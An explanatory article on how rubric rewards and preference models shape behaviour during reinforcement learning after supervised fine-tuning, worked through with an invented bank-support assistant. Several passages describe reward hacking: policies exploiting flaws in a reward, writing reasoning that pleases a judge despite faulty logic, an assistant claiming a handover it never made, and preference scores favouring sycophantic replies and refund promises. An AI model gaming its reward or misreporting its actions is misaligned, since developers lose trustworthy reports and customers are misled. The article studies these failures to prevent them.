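# Rubric rewards and learned preference models: which keeps fine-tuned behaviour intact during reinforcement learning?

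## How fine-tuning and reinforcement learning shape behaviour, and what regression means

A pretrained language model can reliably do little more than continue a text. Developers turn it into a usable product mainly through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. SFT trains the model to reproduce example answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Most developers run SFT first. Reinforcement learning then tends to improve whatever the score measures, but it can undo part of what the model learned from SFT.

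There are two main kinds of reward, or score, for open-ended answers. A rubric reward checks each answer against a written list of criteria, usually weighted, and gives credit for those the answer meets. A preference model is a separate model trained on pairs of answers to give a higher score to the one that people (or another AI system) preferred. The argument for rubrics as a safeguard is that a developer can name each requirement in the reward, whereas a preference model learns a requirement only to the extent that it affected which answers were preferred.

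In an invented example, a bank wants a support assistant that answers in the customer's language, cites the policy page for any fee, never promises a refund, stays under 150 words and hands fraud reports to a person. Its staff write a few thousand conversations in which every answer follows these rules, then fine-tune a model on them. The resulting model is the SFT checkpoint, from which reinforcement learning starts. The bank now wants clearer and more useful answers that still follow the five rules. Some of the rules are easy to check. A program can count words, for example, but a reader has to judge whether "we'll see about getting that back to you" amounts to promising a refund.

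### Supervised fine-tuning as imitation

SFT works token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt x and an example answer y, training adjusts the model so that each token of y becomes more probable after the tokens before it. The loss, as *RASFT* (2026) gives it, is the average over all examples of

L = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where π is the policy, meaning the model seen as a probability distribution over answers. Developers usually leave the customer's words out of the sum, as Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, explains, so that the model learns how to respond and not how to ask.

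The formula gives every token of the answer the same weight, so in the bank's data the link to the policy page counts for no more than the greeting. The loss also contains no wrong answers. The model sees thousands of replies without a refund promise, but never sees a reply with one marked as wrong. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) encountered this limit in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, when they fine-tuned open models to reason in Greek. One of their models, built on Alibaba's Qwen, put its answer into the part of the output reserved for reasoning in 3.5% of cases, and they argue that clean examples alone plausibly cannot bring such a rate to zero. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that SFT can also produce superficial imitation or memorisation when the examples differ a good deal from what the model would write itself, and that small models suffer most. An SFT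 checkpoint therefore seldom behaves exactly as its developers intended.

### Reinforcement learning and GRPO

Reinforcement learning trains the policy on its own answers instead of example answers. The policy samples complete answers to a prompt, the reward scores each one, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook, stresses that, unlike in SFT, the training signal applies to the whole response and also indicates which kinds of response the model should avoid.

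Much of the work on rubric rewards uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt GRPO samples a group of G answers and collects their rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of answer i says how far its reward lies above or below the average of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation. Every token in the answer receives the same advantage. A positive advantage makes those tokens more probable and a negative one makes them less probable, with a cap on how much a single update can gain by changing these probabilities. The older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs a second large network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory that network would need.

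Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant about an overdraft fee, and the policy generates four answers with rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training reinforces the best answer, discourages the worst, and does neither to the other two.

Only reward differences within a group count, so the model learns nothing from a group in which all answers earn the same reward. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) draws new answers when this happens. It turns this resampling off in its comparison run with a pass-or-fail reward so that the stall in learning is visible.

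Dividing by the standard deviation penalises a rare lapse more heavily than a common one, provided the reward registers it. If eight answers are each scored 1 or 0, four passes and four failures give advantages of +1 and −1, but with seven passes the single failure gets −2.65. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an earlier version of Lambert's textbook, treats this as a bias of the method, because questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong receive larger advantages. The Dr. GRPO variant drops the division, and *From Structure to Validity* (2026) uses it for its rubric runs. Two runs that are both reported as "GRPO on a rubric" may therefore penalise the same lapse quite differently.

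### The KL penalty

Developers often add a cost for moving the policy away from a reference model. Training then maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers that the policy generates. It is zero when both models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that the reference would rarely produce. The coefficient β sets the weight of the KL term, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference and leaves it less room to increase the reward. The KL term is usually included to limit over-optimisation, which is training past the point where a rising reward still means better answers.

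Whether the penalty keeps the model close to its SFT behaviour depends on the choice of reference model. *DeepSeekMath* describes the reference as usually the initial SFT model, and *V-Rubrics* (2026) starts both the policy and the frozen reference from the same SFT checkpoint. However, the iterative form of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* resets the reference to the current policy at the start of each round. From the second round on, the penalty keeps the model close to a policy that has already moved away from the SFT model.

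Settings also vary widely. *DeepSeekMath* samples 64 answers per question with β at 0.04, the *Expert-Guided Rubrics* runs sample 8 with β at 0.1, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos sample 8 with no KL term. Even a strong penalty can't specifically protect the behaviour the bank wants to keep, because its size depends on how far the probabilities move, regardless of which behaviour changes with them.

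### Training recipes from 2022 to 2026

SFT followed by reinforcement learning against a preference model became the standard recipe in 2022 with OpenAI's InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and trained a reward model on rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts. They then ran PPO on 31,000 prompts with a KL penalty for diverging from the SFT model. The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI said in a post on the work that the whole procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data used for pretraining.

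According to Lambert and Timbers (2026) in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, open recipes of 2024 such as Tülu 3 went from SFT to direct preference optimisation, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and then to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They report that DeepSeek R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the main stage of post-training in 2025.

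In many 2026 recipes, developers train several specialist models, each with SFT and reinforcement learning in its own field. They then train one general student model to match the relevant specialist token by token on answers the student generates. Xiaomi's MiMo Flash V2 introduced this pattern in January, and DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra extended it to ten or more specialists. But GLM-5 still runs several reinforcement learning stages in sequence, and MAI-Thinking-1 stays closer to the R1 recipe. Lambert and Timbers say one reason for training specialists separately is that when mathematics, coding and tool use share one reinforcement learning run, improving one eventually makes another worse.

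*Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) describes how rubrics came to be used for reinforcement learning on tasks where no program can check the answer. Rubrics can also be used before reinforcement learning. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a teacher model that can see the rubric first guides a student that cannot, and the student is then trained with GRPO on the rubric reward. Reinforcement learning therefore starts from a distilled model. Because training has several stages, we need to specify the starting checkpoint when claiming that a behaviour survived.

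### Behaviour regression

A behaviour regression is a drop from the SFT checkpoint in how often the model does something it was taught to do. If the bank's assistant cites the policy page on 96 of 100 test questions about fees before reinforcement learning and on 81 afterwards, citation has regressed by 15 percentage points. The test must be held out, meaning that it plays no part in the training reward. Kirouane and Petrocheilos made this a rule of their study, reasoning that a model exploiting a flaw in its reward inflates the reward itself.

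The fall also has to be larger than chance variation would explain. In the same paper, three SFT runs that differed only in random seed varied by 7.7 points in average accuracy. The language of the reasoning stayed the same, but the share of answers lacking the requested final line was 10%, 41% and 3%. Some behaviours evidently vary far more than others from run to run, so a drop in a formatting habit between two single runs may mean very little.

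Measurements from their later reinforcement learning round on the Qwen model help distinguish regression from similar effects. The run below rewarded correct answers, the requested format and finishing within the length limit, with no reward term for language. A control run used random rewards.

| Behaviour | SFT checkpoint | After random rewards | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
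| Reasons in Greek on Greek questions | 97.98% | 98.06% | 98.22% |
| Omits the requested answer line | 24.1% | 22.1% | 2.5% |
| Reasons in English when told to, on Greek questions | 44.8% | 44.1% | 48.8% |

SFT taught the Greek reasoning, and reinforcement learning left it intact. The other two rows show behaviour that SFT never properly taught. If obedience to the English instruction had stayed at 45%, that would have been a defect but not a regression. Testing only the final model cannot distinguish a defect from a regression, because the score is low whether the behaviour was lost or never learned.

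Loss of general ability is a separate matter. Ouyang and colleagues reported an "alignment tax": after reinforcement learning, their models did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension, commonsense completion and French-to-English translation. Mixing pretraining updates into the run greatly reduced these declines without lowering the contractors' preference for the answers. Because the tests covered broad skills and the baseline was the original GPT-3, the finding is little evidence of whether the behaviour from the demonstrations survived. The bank's assistant could get worse at translation and still cite every fee correctly, or keep its benchmark scores and start promising refunds.

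Conversely, a formatting failure can look like a loss of ability. One of the Greek models, built on OpenAI's Gpt-OSS, scored 7.3 points below its base model across nine Greek benchmarks after SFT. Adding a small set of examples that ended with the requested answer line recovered 4.1 of those points, so much of the apparent loss came from not finishing answers in the right form.

A fall can also be a deliberate trade for another goal. If the bank decides that fraud warnings need 180 words and raises its limit, fewer answers will stay under 150, but that shouldn't count as damage. The decision has to come before the result, or it is only an excuse. Kirouane and Petrocheilos decided in advance that no gain elsewhere would count if Greek reasoning fell below 97.0%. This made Greek reasoning a gate, a condition that must be met before anything else counts. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors put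 helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A fall on the final test could therefore reflect the priorities behind the reward as much as any failure of training.

### Two questions for the evidence

Evidence about rubric rewards has to show whether reinforcement learning on them preserves the behaviour that SFT taught, and whether it does so better than reinforcement learning on a preference model would. Answering one of these questions does not settle the other.

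Answering the first question requires the same held-out check before and after training. The Greek study includes this check for a reward made entirely of coded rules, on one model family with one seed per run. It did not train against a preference model, so it cannot answer the second question, which requires two runs from the same SFT checkpoint, with the same prompts and amount of training, that differ only in the reward. *V-Rubrics* starts its runs from the same checkpoint, but it compares rubric rewards with an answer-level reward, not a preference model.

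Comparing the answer quality of finished models can leave both questions unanswered. Customers might strongly prefer the rubric-trained assistant even though both assistants had stopped handing fraud reports to a person. Researchers would discover this only by running the same test conversations on the SFT checkpoint.

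## Writing requirements as a rubric and grading answers against it

A rubric can protect the bank's rules only if someone writes each rule so that a grader can apply it to a single answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgement, an analytic rubric scores dimensions such as accuracy and tone separately, and an atomic rubric reduces every criterion to one yes-or-no statement. The atomic form suits a developer who worries about regression, because a lost habit changes the verdict on one criterion instead of slightly lowering an overall score.

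### From a vague instruction to atomic criteria

If a manager at the bank starts with the requirement "be careful about money", two graders could disagree about whether a reply was careful, and the developers couldn't learn what to fix from either verdict. It helps to begin by listing the ways a reply could go wrong, such as promising a refund or quoting a fee without its source.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, automate this step. They generate answers of varying quality to an instruction, then have a model write a checklist of all the ways those answers could fail. They compared this with asking a model to turn the instruction directly into a checklist. In their own ratings of checklists for 50 instructions, listing failures raised the atomicity score from 68 to 90 and the comprehensiveness score from 74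 to 82. GPT-4o's ratings of checklists for all 500 instructions were almost the same for both methods on atomicity and higher for the direct method on comprehensiveness, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The bank's list might now contain the compound criterion "does not promise a refund and cites the policy page for any fee". A reply that cites the page but promises a refund fails it, and so does a reply that gets both parts wrong, so the two get the same score even though the first is better. Splitting the criterion lets each rule have its own verdict and weight. Compound criteria are easy to overlook. Viswanathan and colleagues define an atomic requirement as one that focuses on a single aspect of quality, yet the requirement they add to every checklist has two numbered parts, one about staying on topic and one about matching the context.

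A grader must also be able to decide each criterion from the material it is given. A grader that doesn't know the fee can't apply "The fee is correct". *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) aims to make every criterion self-contained by writing the fact into it. For a question about a patient with severe acidosis, one criterion requires the answer to recommend about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. The bank's equivalent would be "states that the overdraft fee is 12 euros", which someone has to update whenever the fee changes.

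The rule about fraud reports is harder to grade, because the assistant can write "I've passed this to a colleague" without passing anything on. The grader therefore needs a record of the assistant's actions as well as its words. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents on banking tasks, uses program checks for all 25 of its criteria on required actions.

Some criteria apply only to some prompts. For example, the citation rule is irrelevant to a question about opening hours, and counting it as met or unmet would shift every answer's score by the same amount. *Bank-World* instead divides the points earned by the total weight of the criteria that apply. The bank should decide whether a rule applies by looking at the question, not the answer. Otherwise, an assistant that dodged a question about the overdraft fee would be exempt from the citation rule and could outscore one that gave the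 figure but forgot the link.

A similar loophole can arise when the judge is unsure. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for grading with rubrics, lets the judge return "cannot assess". The developer chooses whether that verdict is excluded from the score, counts as zero, earns partial credit or counts as a failure. Excluding it may benefit vague answers.

The wording of a prohibition has to match the sign of its weight. The bank can give "makes no promise of a refund" a positive weight or "promises a refund" a negative one, but swapping the weights reverses the incentive. A sample rubric in *Rubrics as Rewards* gives a weight of −1 to the requirement that an answer must *not* make a certain mistake about solubility. Read literally, this rubric takes a point from an answer that avoids the mistake. In their training runs, Gunjal and colleagues phrased such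 pitfalls positively and gave them a weight of +0.9, which removes the ambiguity.

### Atomic and objective criteria

Atomicity and objectivity are separate properties. A criterion is atomic if it makes one claim, and objective if a grader can settle it without a matter of opinion. The bank could write criteria of all four sorts:

| | Objective | Subjective |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | "Has fewer than 150 words" | "Sounds polite" |
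| Compound | "Has fewer than 150 words and links to the policy page" | "Sounds polite and explains the fee clearly" |

Splitting a compound criterion fixes it, but "sounds polite" would still be subjective. The bank could replace it with "greets the customer" and "contains no insults", which are easier to check. But a curt and dismissive reply can pass both, so the rubric would reward something narrower than politeness.

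The refund rule is atomic and fairly objective, except when an answer makes a vague half-promise. A longer definition helps by specifying that telling the customer the money will come back counts as a promise, but explaining how to apply for a refund doesn't. The developers can also show the judge a few graded examples. Rao and Callison-Burch's framework includes this option and balances the examples between met and unmet verdicts to avoid biasing the judge towards either one.

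### Choosing between a program and a judge

Besides counting words, a program can detect the language of a reply and confirm that a link leads to the right policy page. The refund rule needs a judge, because a program that searched for "refund" would wrongly flag "we can't promise a refund" and miss promises that avoid the word. But the judge is a language model, and Viswanathan and colleagues note that language models struggle with discrete properties of a text, such as whether a letter occurs at least three times.

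The balance between grading by program and grading by judge depends on the task. In *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents for safety, programs grade every criterion except whether the agent refused a request, which a judge grades. Viswanathan and colleagues have a model write a checking program only when it is highly confident that a program can check the requirement exactly.

Where both a program and a judge grade the same criterion, the developer must decide which prevails. Viswanathan and colleagues average them. If a reply runs to 190 words and the judge nevertheless gives it 90 out of 100 for brevity, the program's zero brings the score down only to 45. *Bank-World* gives the program the last word, so that a failed check forces the criterion to fail. For a rule as exact as a word limit, there is little reason to let a judge's impression soften the count. (How often judges err on the criteria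 that programs can't decide is a question for the tests on fixed answers.)

### Who writes the criteria

Experts wrote some of the best-known rubrics. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark, physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation (Wolfe, *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*). Gunjal and colleagues count about 48,000 criteria in it, which gives an idea of the labour involved.

Models can write criteria far more cheaply, particularly when they have a good answer to work from. Gunjal and colleagues gave OpenAI models a question with its reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. They produced rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, averaging 7.5 criteria each. The bank's SFT examples are suitable reference answers, so a model could turn each one into a rubric for its question.

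This would probably capture what an example contains, such as the fee and the link, but it might miss the ban on refund promises, which no example mentions. Gunjal and colleagues similarly say that good pitfall criteria are inherently difficult to generate, because the writer has to anticipate a model's most common or critical failures.

Liu, Xu and colleagues, in *OpenRubrics*, derive two types of criteria from pairs of answers in which one is preferred. Hard rules come from explicit requirements in the user's request. Principles are general qualities that a model infers by comparing the preferred answer with the rejected one. For example, one request in their data was to put "I was delighted to hear from you" into the negative, and the rejected answer was "I did not hear from you". The resulting hard rule required a negative sentence, and one of the principles required the rewrite to preserve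 the original meaning. The model must also restate every principle so that it fits any topic. A filter then discards rubrics that fail to lead a judge to the preferred answer.

The division depends on where a criterion comes from, which doesn't always match how easy it is to check. One of their sample rubrics, for a character description, lists both "fewer than two paragraphs" and "strong imagery and creative language" as hard rules because the user requested both. The judge's prompt therefore requires it to first identify a "gatekeeper", the most important rule it can verify objectively, and only then compare the answers on everything else.

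This method has a serious gap for the bank, because customers don't ask the assistant to avoid promising refunds. That requirement would become a hard rule only if the bank put its own instructions into the request. It could become a principle only if preferred and rejected answers happened to differ on it, and a principle may not mention anything as specific as a bank's refund policy. Rubrics generated from comparisons depend on what people happened to prefer, just as preference models do, so the bank would have to add its own rules by hand.

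Those rules apply to every conversation, but the facts a good answer needs vary by question. Developers can use fixed criteria, criteria written for each prompt, or both. Gunjal and colleagues tested four fixed criteria (correctness, completeness, concision and usefulness) and found that training with them produced weaker models than training with rubrics written for each prompt. But those criteria described general virtues rather than specific habits that SFT had taught, so the result doesn't show that a fixed refund rule would work badly. It makes sense for the bank to use five fixed rules plus a few criteria for the facts each question needs.

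### From verdicts to a single reward

Reinforcement learning needs one number per answer. The usual formula, which Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation, is a normalised weighted sum:

r = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ

wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and vᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 when all weights are positive, and makes rewards comparable across prompts with different numbers of criteria.

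Negative weights require a change. If they entered the denominator, a perfect answer could score above 1. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the common form, which divides by the positive weights alone and cuts off anything outside the range from 0 to 1:

r = clip( Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ₍wᵢ>0₎ wᵢ )

For a negatively weighted criterion, vᵢ = 1 means the answer did what the criterion forbids. Rao and Callison-Burch add a rule for rubrics with only penalties, where the score starts at 1 and falls with each violation.

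Alternatively, the developer can use implicit aggregation, which shows the judge the whole rubric and requests a single rating. Gunjal and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 10 and prompt the judge to consider all the criteria together. The developer no longer has to choose numerical weights, and this version did slightly better in their training runs. But one rating is a coarse measure of several rules. The judge might give 9 to a reply of 140 words and 9 to the same reply at 170, in which case the reward would not reflect the length limit. The developer also loses the separate verdicts that would show which rule the model had started to break.

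A weighted sum also assumes that each criterion matters independently of the others. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) criticises it for treating the rubric as an unordered checklist. If a reply states the wrong overdraft fee, its explanation of how to avoid the fee is worth little, yet a plain sum still gives the explanation full credit. The paper instead proposes representing the dependencies between criteria as a graph and computing the reward from that graph.

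### The bank's rubric, worked through

A customer asks about the overdraft fee. The fraud rule doesn't apply, so four criteria remain: using the right language (weight 3), including the citation (2), not promising a refund (4) and staying within the word limit (1). The policy generates four answers. A meets every criterion, B is too long, C promises a refund, and D is in the wrong language and lacks the citation.

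The weights add up to 10, so A earns 1.0, B earns 0.9, C earns 0.6 and D earns 0.5. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.206, and GRPO turns the rewards into these advantages:

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A, meets all four | 1.0 | +1.21 |
| B, too long | 0.9 | +0.73 |
| C, promises a refund | 0.6 | −0.73 |
| D, wrong language, no citation | 0.5 | −1.21 |

Training discourages C less than D, even though the refund rule has the largest of the four weights, because the weighted sum adds the language and citation weights together, for a total of 5. An answer that promises a refund would always score worst only if the refund rule weighed more than the other three combined.

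B breaks the word limit but still has a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely. The three answers within the limit have advantages that sum to −0.73, so on balance this group trains the policy to write longer answers, even though the rubric includes a word limit. Over many groups, the effect cancels out if length is unrelated to the other criteria. But if longer answers are more likely to include the link, it doesn't cancel out, and the policy could gradually stop following a word limit it learned in SFT, despite the limit's weight of 1 in the rubric.

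Writing the refund rule as a penalty of −4 changes the rewards to 1.0, 0.83, 0.33 and 0.17. The advantages stay the same because GRPO normalises scale. Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, would make larger updates under the penalty version. The cut-off at zero also matters in groups of worse replies. Under the positive wording, a refund promise in the wrong language scores 0.3, and the same reply without its link scores 0.1. Under the penalty version both score 0, so the reply with the link is no longer preferred.

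The same point about scale limits the argument in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, 2026) that adding up criteria weakens the training signal. Lan had the open model Qwen3-4B write 16 answers to each HealthBench prompt. The variance of the weighted total was 0.10, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for separate classes of criteria such as accuracy or completeness. Averaging narrows the spread, but GRPO widens it again when it divides by the standard deviation. Adding up the criteria does, however, discard the information about which ones an answer met.

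### Partial credit, all-or-nothing credit and gates

The weighted sum gives partial credit, whereas an all-or-nothing reward gives an answer 1 if it meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. In the bank's group, A would then have an advantage of +1.73 and the other three answers −0.58 each. Training would discourage B, which ran a little long, just as strongly as C, which promised a refund.

All-or-nothing credit also becomes rarer as the rubric grows. If a policy meets each of ten criteria 80% of the time, independently, only about 11% of its answers are perfect. About 40% of groups of eight would contain no perfect answer, so those groups would give GRPO no learning signal.

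A gate applies the strict treatment only to selected rules. *Bank-World* multiplies the weighted sum by G, which is 1 if the answer meets every mandatory criterion and 0 otherwise. If the refund rule is a gate, C's reward falls from 0.6 to 0 and the other rewards stay the same. The mean reward drops to 0.6 and the standard deviation rises to about 0.394.

| Answer | Advantage without gate | Advantage with refund gate |
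|---|---|---|
| A, meets all four | +1.21 | +1.02 |
| B, too long | +0.73 | +0.76 |
| C, promises a refund | −0.73 | −1.52 |
| D, wrong language, no citation | −1.21 | −0.25 |

C is now clearly the worst answer, as the bank intended. But training now barely discourages D, although D is as bad as before. Advantages are relative, so a very low reward for one answer makes the others look acceptable. A gate on one taught rule can therefore weaken the protection of another, at least in groups where some answer fails the gate.

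Part of this comes from counting the refund rule twice, since every answer that passes the gate also gets the rule's 4 points. If the rule is only a gate and the sum covers the other three criteria, D's reward falls to 0.17 and its advantage to −0.78, while C's advantage becomes −1.18. The bank would probably prefer this version.

Gates differ in how much of the reward they remove. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the weighted sum by the verdict on each criterion written to block an exploit, so a single violation cancels the whole reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) grades criteria on a scale and sets the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. It has a separate gate for faults of form, including repetition loops and mixed languages. When an answer breaks a strict criterion, *RUBAS* penalises the dimension that criterion belongs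 to and still counts the other dimensions.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* takes a middle course by grouping criteria. A group counts only if the answer meets all of its criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care, so a policy gains little from meeting only the easy criteria in a group. The total reward is still a weighted sum across groups.

An experiment in the same paper measured what each version rewards by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and regrading them. Under the plain sum, naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, no more than the change from a harmless paraphrase. Grouping the same criteria without rewording them eliminated the gain from naming an item, but deletion still lowered the reward by only 0.8. With the failure clauses added, deletion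 lowered it by 2.2 points, and recommending a needless high-risk test, which the plain sum had not penalised, lowered it by 5.8. These figures measure the reward's incentives before any training. They don't show whether a behaviour learned in SFT would survive, or whether a preference model would have done better.

A gate also magnifies grading mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags a refund promise in a good reply, the reply loses 40% of its reward under a weighted sum and all of it under a gate. Gates are therefore safest on criteria that a program can check or that a judge decides reliably. When every answer in a group fails the gate, the policy learns nothing from that prompt, even if only some of the answers were in the right language. A rule that the SFT checkpoint already follows almost every time is therefore a better candidate for a gate than one it often breaks.

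### The cost of grading, and whether to grade the reasoning

Grading against atomic criteria takes more judge calls than giving a single overall rating, which needs only one call per answer. Rao and Callison-Burch make a separate call for each criterion so that the verdict on one doesn't affect the next. The number of calls per answer is therefore the number of criteria times the number of judges. The training runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* use 64 prompts per step, eight answers per prompt and 300 steps, or 153,600 answers. At that scale, with one judge, the bank would need about 307,000 calls for two judged rules and over 1.1 million for a rubric of 7.5 criteria.

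Viswanathan and colleagues went further and averaged 25 scores from the judge for each checklist item, which made the judge the slowest part of their pipeline. This was practical because they graded two answers per prompt only once, before training on the resulting pairs, whereas GRPO has to grade new answers at every step.

Lan saves time by rewarding one class of criteria at a time and switching between classes. A training step took 90 seconds instead of 220 with the smallest model, and 180 instead of 340 with the largest. The drawback for a developer trying to preserve several habits is that the word limit isn't rewarded while training rewards accuracy alone, so the policy may drift before training switches to the limit. Checking rules with programs instead of the judge saves money without this risk.

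Developers must also decide whether to grade the reasoning as well as the final answer. The main argument for grading the reasoning, given by Chen and colleagues, is that a model can reach a correct answer by faulty logic. The bank's assistant might read the wrong row of a fee table and still answer 12 euros, because two accounts have the same fee. A grader given only the answer would reward the mistake. But reasoning is often much longer than the answer, so it takes more compute to grade, and a policy rewarded for how its reasoning reads may learn to write reasoning that the judge scores highly, even if the logic is faulty.

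What to grade should depend on where the taught behaviour occurs. All but one of the bank's rules concern what the customer reads, so grading the answer is enough for those. The exception is the handover of fraud reports, which the action log covers. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek models, the taught behaviour was in the reasoning, so a grader that read only the answers could have missed a switch to English.

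## How a preference model learns to score answers

Instead of using a rubric, the bank could ask people which of two answers they prefer. Each judgement produces one record containing the customer's message, both answers and a mark on the preferred one. Thousands of these records make up the training data for a preference model.

Ranking several answers at once is faster than judging separate pairs. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors four to nine answers per prompt and split each ranking into pairs, so nine answers gave 36 comparisons. They built the scorer from an SFT model by removing the final layer, which predicts tokens, and training the rest to output a score. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so many of the pairs had no clear winner.

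### The Bradley-Terry model

Annotators choose between two answers, but the reward has to be a score for one. Most preference models connect the two with the Bradley-Terry model, named after a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assumes that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

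Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that one is preferred. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to chess Elo ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

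Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is

L = − log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the model scores C 0.9 points higher than A, it predicts a 71% chance that an annotator will pick C. The loss is 0.34 if the annotator picks C and 1.24 if the annotator picks A, so less expected choices change the scores more. If 71 out of 100 annotators pick C, the average loss is lowest when C scores about 0.9 points higher than A.

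The gap between two answers' scores reflects how often people preferred one to the other, not how much better they thought it was. A slightly warmer greeting that everyone notices can produce a wider gap than a serious error that only half the annotators catch. Meta tried to include strength of preference in Llama 2 by requiring wider gaps for pairs that annotators had rated far apart. According to Lambert, Meta dropped this requirement from Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at scale.

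Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model a useful approximation. If C beats A 71% of the time and A beats D 83% of the time, the formula requires C to beat D 92% of the time, but real annotators may not be so consistent. The formula also implies that people almost never choose the worse answer when the gap between the two scores is wide. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that a rater responds at random, since people make careless mistakes even on easy choices.

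### What the score means

The table below shows invented scores that a preference model might give the four replies about the overdraft fee. The last column repeats the advantages from the bank's rubric without a gate.

| Answer | Preference score | Advantage | Advantage under the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, meets all four | 1.2 | +0.08 | +1.21 |
| B, too long | 1.6 | +0.51 | +0.73 |
| C, promises a refund | 2.1 | +1.04 | −0.73 |
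| D, wrong language, no citation | −0.4 | −1.63 | −1.21 |

The preference model predicts that annotators would choose C over A about 71% of the time, so GRPO reinforces the refund promise most strongly and barely reinforces A, the only answer that follows every rule. Both rewards score D low, because annotators can dislike a reply in the wrong language without knowing the bank's policy.

Only the differences between the scores matter. Adding 10 to all four scores would not change any predicted choice or advantage. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that the added constant can also vary between prompts. A score of 2.1 on a fee question therefore can't be compared with 2.1 on a fraud report, and the bank can't set a minimum score for an acceptable reply.

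GRPO also discards the size of the differences between scores, so a near tie can affect training as much as a clear preference. If the four scores were a tenth as far apart, the preference model would give C only a 52% chance of beating A, but the advantages would be identical.

The preference score also doesn't show which requirements a reply met. The rubric gives C a reward of 0.6 and records that it failed the refund rule. With only the preference score of 2.1, the bank would have to edit the reply, score it again and infer from the change what raises the score.

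### Why a refund promise can score highest

C can get its high score even if nothing went wrong in training. Annotators who don't know the refund rule see one reply that explains a fee and another that explains it and offers a refund. Most would reasonably prefer the second, and the model learns to predict that preference.

Experiments on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its users, have also found that people prefer pleasing answers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them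 best rather than that it gave the most useful advice.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions. Under pressure from a user, the version told to put accuracy first answered 81.9% of factual questions correctly, compared with 59.6% for the default version, which had no special instructions. Yet people found the more accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. They rated the versions told to flatter no higher than the default, so users may dislike being contradicted more than they enjoy extra praise. All three studies asked people about their own conversations, and trained annotators might judge more strictly.

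Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because that person will prefer an answer that repeats their own mistake. If so, ratings from the customers who want the refund would be particularly poor data for the bank.

### What changes when the annotators know the rule

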